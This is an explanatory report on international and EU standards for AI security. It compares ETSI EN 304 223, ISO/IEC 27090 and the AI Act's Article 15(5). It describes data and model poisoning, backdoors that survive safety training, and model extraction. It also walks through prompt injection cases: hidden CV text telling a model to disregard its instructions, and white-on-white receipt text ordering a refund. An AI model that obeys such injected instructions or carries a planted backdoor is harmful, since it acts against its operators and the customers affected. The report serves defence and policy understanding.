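# International standards for AI security, and how regulation can keep pace with AI

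## What is AI security, and what kinds of rules govern it?

AI security is the protection of artificial intelligence models, their data and the systems built on them against deliberate attack, theft or manipulation. It is part of cybersecurity and shares its aims of keeping information secret (confidentiality), preventing tampering with data and behaviour (integrity) and keeping the service running (availability). It differs in what it must protect, because a machine-learning model applies patterns that training extracted from large amounts of data, whereas a conventional program follows instructions that somebody wrote. An attacker can therefore interfere with the data, the patterns or the inputs without finding a bug in the code.

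Rules on AI security range from voluntary guidance to laws with penalties. International standards bodies, government cyber agencies and volunteer groups of engineers write most of them, and legislatures have begun to turn parts of them into legal duties. Agreeing on a standard can take years, while AI models change within months, so rule writers also have to decide how to revise their rules.

### Attack, accident and misuse

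AI safety is the broader aim of preventing harm from AI systems, whether or not anyone attacks them. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates the two more sharply, treating safety as protection against accidents and security as protection against adversaries. It illustrates the difference with an example from communications engineering. Noise on a line can garble a message, so the sender adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the recipient computes again and compares. A checksum is useless against a person who alters the message on purpose, because that person can recompute the checksum too. Detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key.

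AI products show the same split. A self-driving car may behave well in ordinary traffic and still be open to remote hacking, while a medical system may keep its records secure but give biased advice. The categories also overlap. If someone hijacks the car and crashes it, a security breach has caused a safety failure. Not everyone uses the terms this way, either. Lin and colleagues point out that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use as a safety matter, so "safety" in a policy document may well include security.

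*Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a study for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, distinguishes between attacks on AI systems, the use of AI to defend networks, and the use of AI to attack them. AI security deals with the first. A bank that trains a model to spot fraudulent logins is using AI for cybersecurity, and it is doing AI security when it stops fraudsters from corrupting that model.

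Some specialists prefer a wider meaning. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes defensive AI tools, whether a model makes cyberattacks easier, and how to contain AI systems that might themselves act maliciously. The wider meaning suits a research agenda, but the narrower one is more useful for rules, because protecting a model and policing what people do with it are often jobs for different parties and need different checks.

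### The main attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks on AI systems. Which attacks are possible depends largely on whether the attacker can reach the training data, the model itself, or only the inputs and outputs of a finished system.

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The classic case is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which went onto Twitter in 2016 and kept learning from the people who talked to it. Hostile users taught it to post abuse, and Microsoft took it down within a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Attackers can also poison data that models learn from on the open web. Some training sets are only lists of web addresses,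 and an attacker can buy some of the domains on the list and put new content on them.

Model poisoning alters the model directly rather than its training data. Many developers build on models that others trained, so an attacker can publish a model that looks useful but contains a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. For example, a code-writing model might produce insecure programs only when the request contains a certain phrase. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived further training by the new user, and others in which they survived additional safety training.

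Adversarial inputs exploit a model's blind spots without changing the model. Small changes to a stop sign can make an image classifier read it as a speed limit sign. Criminals tend to use cruder methods. ID.me, an American identity-checking service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits. Researchers also found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, without the mathematical optimisation common in research papers.

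Prompt injection means putting instructions in a model's input that make it act against the wishes of its operator or user. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* describes a recruiter who has a language model score job applications. A candidate adds invisible text to a CV, telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This is an "indirect" injection because the candidate never uses the recruiter's system. In a direct injection, the user types the hostile instructions, for instance to get round a chatbot's refusals. Prompt injection can do more harm when the target is an AI agent, a system that takes actions through software tools. For example, a malicious email could make an agent forward private messages to the attacker.

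Models can also leak private data, because they memorise parts of their training data that repeated prompting can recover. Researchers have extracted fragments of *New York Times* articles by giving a model one sentence and letting it continue, and the same approach can yield phone numbers and email addresses. Sometimes the attacker only wants to know whether a particular person's record was in the training set. If the set came from a study of patients with a rare disease, confirming that the record was included reveals that the person has the disease.

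Another threat is theft of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model, and the simplest case is an insider who takes the files. Gekker and colleagues put the investment behind the weights of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) in the billions of dollars, and regard foreign intelligence services as a main threat. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI laboratories, and they disclose that interest. The US government's 2024 threat assessment, which they cite, also describes AI as a priority target. Attackers can also extract parts of a model without breaking in. Researchers have worked out one internal layer and some of the dimensions of commercial language models by sending them well-chosen queries, though this is far from the whole model.

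### Why a patch rarely settles the matter

When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, the maker fixes the faulty code and releases an update. This can work well against SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a poorly written program runs them. Developers prevent this by passing form entries to the database separately, as data, so the database engine cannot run them as commands, whatever they contain.

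David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that language models have no built-in way to separate instructions from data. A model receives both in one stream of text and predicts the next piece of it. Developers can train a model to favour the operator's instructions, or mark untrusted passages, but these measures make a successful attack less likely without removing the flaw.

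Other attacks are hard to patch for related reasons. The fault in a poisoned model lies somewhere among millions or billions of numbers, so nobody can trace it to a line of code. Retraining on cleaner data helps only if someone can find the bad samples, which may be very difficult in a large collection. Developers can defend against adversarial inputs by training the model on examples of the attack, but this takes extra computation and usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on normal inputs. Published defences have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues describe one pair of researchers who got past 10 methods of detecting adversarial inputs, and a team that broke 13 defences. Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions, but nobody has such proofs for the machine-learning methods in wide use, so a defence that has worked so far may still be broken.

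There are exceptions. Poisoning through purchased domains has a simple fix: the publisher of a dataset issues a cryptographic fingerprint of each item, and the downloader rejects any item that doesn't match. Weights are files on a computer, so encryption, access controls and up-to-date servers protect them much as they protect other files, though patching a server cannot recover a stolen copy.

Much of the rest of security consists of limiting the damage an attack can do. David C recommends ordinary, non-AI restrictions around the model, so that a system that reads emails from strangers has no access to powerful tools. A regulator can set a firm a deadline for closing a known hole in a web server, but with present knowledge no firm could obey an order to make a chatbot immune to prompt injection, so rule-writers mostly have to ask for careful design, testing and monitoring.

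### From advice to statute

The weakest kind of rule is a guideline, which is only advice. For example, NIST's taxonomy of attacks includes a notice that it creates neither a legal requirement nor a legal defence.

A technical standard is a document that sets out requirements or guidance agreed by the members of a standards body. It is voluntary, but it is written so that compliance can be checked. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains the convention: "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. An assessor can therefore go through the text and check that each "shall" has been met.

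A contract can make a standard binding. If a hospital buys a diagnostic model under a contract that requires the supplier to meet a standard, failing to meet it is a breach of contract. The supplier normally owes this duty only to the hospital.

A European standards body writes a harmonised standard at the request of the European Commission, which then cites it in the EU's *Official Journal*. Bisconti and Galisai stress that this citation gives the standard its legal effect; without it, the text is an ordinary voluntary standard. Even after citation, a firm may choose not to follow the standard and prove by other means that it meets the law.

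A statute binds everyone it covers, whether or not they have agreed to it. Legislators seldom include engineering detail. Instead, they often write an open-ended legal duty, which states an aim such as "appropriate" security without specifying the details. For high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, harmonised standards are meant to supply those details.

### Checking, and the benefit of the doubt

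Conformity assessment means checking that a product or organisation meets stated requirements, and either the maker or an outside body may do it. EU product law offers a range of routes, from internal control, where the maker does its own checks and keeps the paperwork, to full quality assurance, where a third party examines the maker's whole quality system. Self-assessment is cheap, but the maker decides the result and has the most to gain from a pass. Outside assessment needs assessors who understand the product, and in 2023 Bezombes and colleagues found no standards that covered the skills and tools of the people who would assess AI.

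AI complicates both routes. The same model can give different outputs for the same input, so two laboratories following the same test procedure may get different results. Bisconti and Galisai propose that assessors check whether measured properties stay within declared limits, instead of requiring identical outputs.

A product that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means the law takes it to meet the matching legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. The European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, a question-and-answer page on AI standards, describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, which leaves public authorities to disprove conformity. Suppose the law requires a firm's system for screening job applicants to have security suited to the risk. Without a harmonised standard, the firm has to justify each of its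 choices to an inspector, but if it follows one, it can show that it did what the standard requires, and an inspector who still has doubts must find the evidence.

The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard covers, and an annex maps the standard's clauses to the provisions of the law. The European Commission has also endorsed a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The code helps firms comply but does not give them this presumption.

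### Who writes the documents

In 2026, Gekker and colleagues complained that AI security still had no agreed standards, even though many organizations were writing them. ETSI has EN 304 223, ISO and IEC have been working on 27090, and several other kinds of organization publish in the same field.

| Body | Who takes part | What it produces | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC (International Organization for Standardization; International Electrotechnical Commission) | National standards bodies, through experts they nominate | International standards, specifications and reports | Only through a law or contract |
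| CEN-CENELEC (the European counterparts of ISO and IEC) | European national standards bodies, with experts from industry, academia and civil society | European standards, some of them harmonised | Voluntary; presumption of conformity after citation |
| ETSI (European Telecommunications Standards Institute) | Companies, public bodies and research institutes that join directly | European standards, specifications and reports | Voluntary; presumption of conformity after citation |
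| NIST | US government scientists, outside co-authors, public commenters | Guidelines, frameworks, vocabularies | Voluntary, unless another rule requires it |
| National cyber agencies, such as the NCSC | Government specialists | Guidance and warnings | Usually not |
| Industry groups, such as OWASP (Open Worldwide Application Security Project) | Volunteers and company engineers | Risk rankings, checklists, tools | Only through a contract |

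The Vienna Agreement lets CEN adopt ISO's standards, and the Frankfurt Agreement lets CENELEC adopt those of IEC. CEN and CENELEC write their own standards where the international text does not fit EU law. They also divide the subject between two joint committees. JTC 13 covers traditional cybersecurity, and JTC 21 covers AI at large, including data quality and human oversight. The division is awkward because human oversight is also one way to notice an attack. Bezombes and colleagues warned that AI and cybersecurity specialists might take separate approaches to conformity assessment and other matters.

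### From proposal to publication

Procedures for developing standards vary between bodies, but the AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* summarises them in six main stages. In their directives for technical work, ISO/IEC (2026) call these the proposal, preparatory, committee, enquiry, approval and publication stages.

Somebody proposes a project, and the members vote on whether to take it up. A working group of experts writes a draft, which the wider committee comments on and can send back until its members reach consensus. At the enquiry stage, every national member has twelve weeks to vote and comment on the draft. To pass, it needs a two-thirds majority of the committee's participating members, and ISO allows no more than a quarter of all votes to be negative. Countries that took no part in the drafting can therefore help to stop a standard. If the draft passes, there is a vote to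 confirm the final text, and then the standard is published. Since 5 October 2026 the two organisations have worked from a single rulebook, under which a project lapses if it is not approved within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year (ISO, 2026).

The voting helps a standard qualify for the special status that World Trade Organization rules give international standards. A WTO committee has set six principles for deciding which standards qualify, including transparency, openness and consensus, but not speed.

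A harmonised standard requires extra steps at the start and end of the process. The Commission first issues a formal request that identifies the legal provisions the standard must support and sets target dates. Before the final votes, independent consultants appointed by the Commission examine the annex that links the standard to the law. After publication, the Commission reviews the text again and cites it in the *Official Journal* only if it reflects the law accurately. Until the standard is cited, even a firm that follows it fully has no presumption of conformity.

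## What do the international standards for AI security require?

Two international standards deal specifically with AI security. ETSI's EN 304 223, adopted in December 2025, lists requirements for the organisations that build and run AI systems, so an assessor can check a company against it. ISO/IEC 27090, published in October 2026, is closer to a reference book on attacks and defences, so a company cannot pass or fail it.

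### Scope and roles in EN 304 223

ETSI EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), sets minimum requirements for AI models and systems, including deep neural networks and generative AI. It does not cover academics who build systems only for research and will not deploy them. The 16-page document is free to download.

It divides those involved into five groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators build it into their organisation's infrastructure and keep it running. Data custodians control who may use the data and protect its integrity. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system, and "affected entities" are people, apps and machines that it affects only indirectly. Nearly all the duties fall on the first three groups. The only duty end-users have of their own is to protect sensitive data from unauthorised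 access.

One organisation can hold several roles. A bank that trains its own fraud-detection model and runs it in-house is both developer and system operator. The roles roughly match those in the EU's AI Act. A developer can be what the Act calls a provider, and an operator can be a deployer, and also a provider if it changes the system.

### Five phases, 13 principles

The standard covers an AI system from the first idea to its deletion. It divides that span into five phases, which contain 13 principles and 72 numbered provisions. Of these provisions, 49 contain a "shall" (a requirement) and the other 23 contain only a "should" (a recommendation).

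| Phase | Principle | Provisions with "shall" | Provisions with only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats and risks | 4 | 1 |
| | 2. Design for security as well as functionality and performance | 8 | 1 |
| | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 5 | 2 |
| | 4. Enable human responsibility | 1 | 4 |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 6 | 1 |
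| | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 | 1 |
| | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 |
| | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 3 | 3 |
| | 9. Test and evaluate | 2 | 4 |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations | 2 | 2 |
| | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 1 | 3 |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 0 |

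At the design stage, before deciding to build, a company has to write down the problem it wants to solve, the security risks AI would bring and how it would deal with them. Its staff need AI security training that fits their jobs. If the system will connect to other systems, it must have only the permissions its function requires. Developers also have to manage the risk from abilities the product does not use. For example, a model that can read images gives attackers an extra way in, even if the product handles only text.

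Development has the most provisions, 31 of the 72. Developers and operators have to keep an inventory of their models, data and other assets, publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities, and prepare plans for incidents and recovery. Private training data has to stay in the training and development environments. When developers pass model components to others, they must release cryptographic hashes, or fingerprints, of those components. They have to document where public training data came from and how they used it, because poisoning is usually discovered after training, "if at all". Recording the web address and the date of collection is only a recommendation, although without those details a developer would struggle to tell whether a poisoned page had entered its training set.

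Once the system is in use, operators must tell end-users where their data goes, what the system's limits are, and when they intend to update the model. Developers must supply security updates "where possible" and have a contingency plan for when they cannot. At the end of a system's life, its owner must securely delete the relevant data and configuration details.

### How strict is "shall"?

A company can ignore every "should" in the standard and still conform, and many of these recommendations concern human oversight, testing and monitoring. For example, operators "shall log system and user actions" but only "should analyse their logs", so a company could meet the standard without anyone reading its logs. Developers must test a system before release, but they don't have to use independent testers or repeat security testing after a major update.

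Some of the mandatory provisions also leave a lot of room for judgement. Where model weights could be confidential, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place", which means someone has to decide what is proportionate. Operators have to apply controls to the risks they find, but they may take into account "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". Two companies running the same system and facing the same threats could therefore comply with quite different defences.

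One provision of the ETSI standard requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems are "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks". If the provision is read literally, nobody can promise to meet it for prompt injection. The standard also includes a warning that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" whatever controls a company applies. An assessor would presumably read the two passages together and look for evidence of serious effort, but the text does not define how much effort is enough. ETSI leaves evaluation to a companion specification, TS 104 216.

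### British origins

Most of the wording of EN 304 223 comes from the British government, which built on advice from an international group of security agencies. The NCSC and its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), released this advice as joint guidelines on 26 November 2023. According to CISA (2023), 23 organisations were behind the guidelines. They came from 18 countries, including Chile, Nigeria, Singapore and South Korea, and companies such as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed.

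NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* has four parts, on design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Much of it describes good practice as though the reader already follows it ("You treat logs as sensitive data"), which is easy to read but gives an assessor little to hold a company to. Its main policy idea is that providers of AI components should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, because those users rarely know enough about the components to judge their risks. If a provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell users what risk they are accepting and how to use the component securely.

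Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) turned this advice into a list of requirements. In a consultation in summer 2024, 80% of respondents supported its plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. DSIT published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. The Code uses "shall" and "should" as the standards bodies do. It also adds an end-of-life phase and replaces the guidelines' single "provider" with developers, system operators and data custodians. The Code is voluntary, so even its "shall" provisions apply only to organisations that choose to follow it.

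DSIT always intended the Code to become the basis for a global standard. The accompanying web page, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), set out a plan to submit the text to ETSI and then update the British version to match the global standard. ETSI has more than 900 member organisations in over 60 countries, so a text adopted there can be used more widely than a British one.

ETSI first issued the text in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and then put it through the approval procedure for a European standard, during which it changed little. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* counted 72 trackable principles in the April version, and the December version has the same number of provisions. The European standard's definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code", a phrase that makes sense only in the British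 original.

Because of the new status, national standards bodies in Europe had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Estonia's did so almost at once, with effect from 31 December 2025. EVS's catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under related directives or regulations. The standard remains voluntary for companies and carries no presumption of conformity. European standards bodies are drafting a different document, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026), with EU law in mind.

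ETSI (2026) has also announced a report, TR 104 159, that will apply the 13 principles to generative AI. Its planned subjects include deepfakes, misinformation and copyright. These mostly concern how people use a model's output, so the report will cover more than AI security in the narrow sense.

### ISO/IEC 27090 as a reference book

ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090 on 14 October 2026 for organisations of every type and size that develop or use AI. The standard is meant to help them understand the possible consequences of attacks on AI systems, and how to detect and mitigate those attacks.

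IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a commentary from a company that runs a website about ISO's security standards, counts at least a dozen threats in the standard. They include data and model poisoning, evasion through carefully crafted inputs, and model theft. Others are membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, and model inversion, which reconstructs information about that data from the model's answers. The standard also covers prompt injection and "output injection", in which a model's output carries an attack into another program. It spends about a page on each threat, describing the attack, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it.

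A separate clause covers how defences interact with threats and with one another, which is useful because companies seldom install one defence at a time. The annexes match attacks to the stages of a system's life and to the assets at risk, and describe AI versions of conventional attacks. They also cover federated learning, in which several organisations or devices train one model while each keeps its own data.

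All of this is guidance. The final draft's German title, listed in *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body, describes the contents as a *Leitfaden*, or "guide". DIN charged at least €233.60 for the draft, while ETSI's download is free, a noticeable difference for a three-person start-up.

IsecT complains that the standard largely ignores accidents such as design flaws, bugs and power failures, and that it does not consider how AI could help to protect a network. These omissions are easy to justify in a standard about deliberate attacks on AI systems. IsecT also complains that the standard barely mentions insiders, which is harder to excuse because an employee can steal a model's weights. Finally, IsecT objects to the emphasis on detecting attacks, because passive protections can work against an attack that nobody has noticed. For instance, an assistant with no access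 to the payroll cannot leak it.

### Where certificates come from

A company that wants a certificate needs to use a management-system standard, which sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself. ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security, requires an organisation to identify its security risks, decide how to treat them, assign responsibilities, and check regularly that the arrangements work. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, applies the same approach to managing AI, including matters well outside security. Outside auditors can certify an organisation to either standard.

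Such a certificate covers the management system and gives little information about any particular model. A company could hold both certificates and still run a chatbot that obeys instructions hidden in a customer's email, as long as it had assessed that risk and decided to accept it.

ISO/IEC 27090 supplies some of the knowledge this process needs. Assessors can only assess threats they know about, and a security team with long experience of stolen passwords may never have heard of membership inference. The team can take the threats from 27090, assess them with the procedure it already uses for 27001, and record which measures it chose and why. IsecT notes that 27090 draws on 42001 for its advice on detection and mitigation. ETSI's standard similarly lists 27001 as a reference under its principle on managing risks, but does not require a company to hold the 27001 certificate.

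### Industry catalogues of attacks

Industry and non-profit groups publish more detailed lists of attacks. OWASP ranks the ten leading risks for applications built on large language models, and its AI Exchange collects threats and countermeasures for AI more widely. ATLAS, run by the American non-profit MITRE, describes attackers' tactics and techniques and includes case studies. It is modelled on MITRE's older catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. OWASP released its first list for language models in August 2023 and a reworked one in November 2024, while MITRE adds to ATLAS as new attacks come to light. EN 304 223 refers readers to the AI Exchange under ten of its 13 principles and to ATLAS under five. It cites both without a date, which under ETSI's rules means the latest version, so the references stay current even when the standard doesn't change. However, a company can conform to the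 standard without reading either. The catalogues have more influence on the guide to applying the standard. DSIT commissioned the original version of the guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect who co-leads the OWASP list, and the guide repeatedly tells chatbot developers to train, design and test against that list.

### An assistant that reads customers' documents

Suppose a furniture retailer wants a website assistant that answers questions, looks up orders and reads PDFs that customers upload, such as receipts and delivery notes. It hires a software firm, which builds the assistant on a language model from a large AI company. A fraudster then uploads a receipt that contains an instruction to approve a full refund, written in white text on a white background.

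Under EN 304 223, the software firm is a developer, as is the AI company that developed the underlying model, and the retailer is the system operator. ETSI's edition of the implementation guide, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), covers a similar chatbot. ETSI wrote the guide for the April 2025 specification, but the European standard's provisions are so close that the guide remains useful.

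#### What the software firm has to do

The software firm must assess the language model's security risks before using it, and must also re-run evaluations on it. The guide allows a chatbot developer to consult evaluations by others instead of re-running them.

The firm must then analyse the threats to the assistant. The standard recommends that the analysis include "data poisoning, model inversion, and membership inference". This list omits the fraudster's method, indirect prompt injection, which appears in the standard's introduction but in none of its 72 provisions. The firm should still identify this threat, because it has to check and clean the data and inputs, and because the guide mentions the danger of uploaded PDFs several times. In one place the guide recommends input validation "to prevent prompt injection attacks", which overstates what validation can do. Elsewhere it more cautiously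 describes cleaning the input as a way to reduce the risk.

The rule on permissions probably does more to protect the retailer. The assistant is allowed only the access its job requires, so it can look up the orders of the customer it is talking to and no one else's. If it can also issue refunds, the firm and the retailer have to assess the risk of that power. The guide suggests listing every connection and its permissions, and asking a security specialist what harm the assistant could do with them. It also recommends working out what would happen if the assistant used its connections in the wrong order or for the wrong purpose. Like the restrictions David C recommends, limits on access still hold after an attacker has fooled the model.

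Before release, the firm has to test the assistant as part of a security assessment. In the guide, this includes trying hidden instructions in PDFs and adding such attacks to the annual penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in. The firm must tell the retailer about any weakness it cannot fix, which will always include prompt injection.

#### What the retailer has to do

The retailer has to run its own tests with the software firm's help before the assistant goes live, and choose controls for the remaining risks. The guide mentions checking and reviewing PDFs. The retailer must also log what the assistant and its users do, and have a tested plan for incidents. For incidents, the guide suggests isolating the malicious queries or, if the language model fails or becomes unreliable, switching to a backup model or prewritten answers.

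The standard recommends building in human oversight but does not require it. The guide gives two examples. If a chatbot books appointments, staff can cancel a wrong booking afterwards. If it offers customers personalised packages, which could bring legal trouble, a member of staff approves each offer before it goes out. A sensible retailer might let the chatbot refund a £15 cushion and send larger refunds to a person, but the standard sets no threshold.

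The retailer has to inform end-users of the threats that the developer could not resolve, and the standard recommends "detailed descriptions of the risks". This duty is awkward for a public website because its end-users include the fraudster. The retailer has to decide how much detail to give. A notice that the assistant may make mistakes when reading documents would be harmless, but an account of exactly which hidden instructions get through would help the next attacker.

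#### What EN 304 223 leaves open

The largest gap is that neither the standard nor the guide sets a pass mark. If testers upload 100 booby-trapped receipts and three produce a refund, neither document has a threshold for deciding whether the assistant is ready. The guide expressly leaves out how to verify that a company has met each provision. It also gives "regularly" no fixed meaning, allowing anything from continuous checks for high-risk systems to annual checks for low-risk ones.

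The company also decides how to rate the risk. The guide rates indirect prompt injection as a high risk for a chatbot that screens job applicants and a low risk for one that summarises internal documents. An assistant that handles refunds falls somewhere between the two, and the standard allows the retailer to rate the risk by its own tolerance for losses. That is reasonable if only the retailer's money is at stake, but less so if the hidden text could make the assistant disclose another customer's address, because that customer had no say in how much risk to take.

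#### What ISO/IEC 27090 adds

Both companies would use the same ISO/IEC 27090 entry on prompt injection, which describes the attack, its consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it. The material on output injection would also be relevant, because the assistant's answer goes to the refund system. The annex that matches attacks to stages and assets could help them split the work, with the software firm focusing on the design and the retailer on the running system.

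The standard imposes no duty on the software firm or the retailer, so the software firm could read the entry and do nothing without breaking any requirement. The two companies have to judge for themselves which threats matter, which defences to buy and who pays for them. If the retailer holds a 27001 certificate, its auditor may ask how it assessed the risks of the assistant, and the entry would give them something specific to discuss.

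#### Putting the standards into a contract

The retailer can make EN 304 223 binding on the software firm by writing it into their contract. It can then check the firm's compliance with whichever of the standard's 49 mandatory provisions apply. ISO/IEC 27090 is harder to use this way because the parties would first have to choose the measures they want and reword them as obligations.

Under EN 304 223, the software firm also has to carry out due diligence on the AI company that supplies its language model, and it should ensure that the company follows the standard too. The guide tells chatbot developers to ask their model and cloud providers for evidence, but a small firm has little power to insist. In the guide's example, a model provider refuses to put terms on encryption, data retention and retraining into the contract, so the developer switches to one that accepts them. Switching works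 only if another provider offers better terms and a good enough model.

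## How does European law make AI security compulsory?

Two European Union laws make AI security compulsory. The AI Act requires it of "high-risk" AI systems and, in a separate article, of the largest general-purpose models. The Cyber Resilience Act requires cybersecurity of most software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. Both laws state these duties in broad terms, so companies have to look for the details in a draft standard, a code of practice, and other standards that European bodies have only begun to publish.

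### Article 15 and the meaning of "high-risk"

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. The security measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks (which extract secrets such as training data) and model flaws. The provider is responsible for meeting these requirements. This is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A provider that fails to comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

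*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places the security duty in Article 15(4), but the draft European standard on the subject correctly cites Article 15(5). Paragraph 4 covers accidental errors and faults, while paragraph 5 covers attacks. The mistake may come from the Commission's original 2021 proposal, which put the security duty in the fourth paragraph. Providers need the correct paragraph number to know which harmonised standard to follow, because robustness against accidents has a separate draft.

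A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under certain EU product laws, such as those covering medical devices and lifts. A system is also high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, recruitment, credit scoring, policing, border control and the courts. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, but it must then document its reasoning and register the system.

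The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component must now be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI that only makes a product more efficient or convenient doesn't count.

The furniture retailer's assistant, which reads receipts and issues refunds, is probably not high-risk. Nannini and colleagues classify customer-service agents as high-risk only when they feed into credit or insurance decisions, but they do classify CV-screening systems as high-risk. Article 15(5) therefore requires a recruitment system to withstand instructions hidden in a CV, but it probably doesn't require the retailer's assistant to withstand the same attack in a receipt.

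After a postponement in 2026, the duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. If a system is already on the market by then, its provider can keep selling new units without meeting the requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This could discourage providers from redesigning old systems to make them more secure, because the redesigned systems would have to meet all the other high-risk duties too.

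Most providers of systems on the Annex III list will assess their own conformity, but providers of biometric systems need an outside assessor unless they have applied harmonised standards in full. A missing standard therefore affects them more than it affects a maker of recruitment software.

### From circumstances to risks in prEN 18282

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard known as prEN 18282, is meant to turn Article 15(5) into something a provider can follow. Clause 5, the first substantive one, sets up a framework linking threats, vulnerabilities and measures. Clauses 6 to 9 take the provider from a description of its system to a list of risks.

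Under clause 6, a firm that sells a system for ranking job applicants, for example, must determine the relevant circumstances, including the system's operational context, its assets and the conditions in which it runs. One important circumstance is that any stranger can send the system a document. The assets include the training data and the model weights. The only mandatory annex covers AI-specific assets.

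Clause 7 covers vulnerabilities, such as a language model's inability to separate instructions from data, and clause 8 covers threats, such as an applicant who hides instructions in a CV. Under clause 9, the provider then decides which risks are relevant and which it can accept. The results go into the wider risk management that the AI Act already requires, because the draft does not create a separate system.

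The draft's definition of risk fits the AI Act slightly awkwardly. The Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and the draft's introduction mentions all three. However, its definition of cybersecurity risk has a note, based on an ISO standard, about threats that "cause harm to an organization". If a manipulated ranking denies a qualified applicant an interview, the organisation may lose very little. A provider that looked only at its own losses would misjudge the risk the Act is meant to reduce.

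### Five targets and five kinds of measure

Clause 10, the longest, covers the measures. It has separate subclauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five items in Article 15(5).

| Target | Meaning in the draft | Example in a recruitment system | Subclauses on measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating training data, or data the system uses or retrieves while running | Fake records teach the model to favour one agency's candidates | 10.1.1 to 10.1.5 |
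| Model poisoning | Manipulating a model's parameters, architecture, training process or pre-trained components | A downloaded language model contains a backdoor | 10.2.1 to 10.2.5 |
| Adversarial attacks or model evasion | Altering the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs | Small changes of wording raise a CV's score | 10.3.2 to 10.3.6 |
| Confidentiality attacks | Extracting or inferring information about the training data, the model or its instructions | Repeated queries reveal whether a named person once applied | 10.4.1 to 10.4.5 |
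| Model flaws | Weaknesses in a model's design, configuration or implementation | One unusual keyword outweighs the rest of the CV | 10.5.1 to 10.5.5 |

Model flaws are weaknesses, while the other four items in the list are attacks. According to the draft, a flaw exists whether or not anybody attacks the system.

Data poisoning shows how the five kinds of measure differ. If the firm retrains its model every month on its clients' hiring decisions, a dishonest recruitment agency could slip in several hundred false records in which everyone who took a certain training course got the job. The model would then start to rank graduates of that course near the top, and the agency could sell places on the course.

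To prevent this, the firm could restrict who may add records and check where the records come from. OWASP's *Development-time threats* points out that when a model keeps learning from new data, some of its training data is in the live system, so protecting the development environment is not enough. To detect the attack, the firm could look for sudden links between one course and success. The draft says detection can take place during training, deployment or operation, so the firm has another chance if it misses the false records at first.

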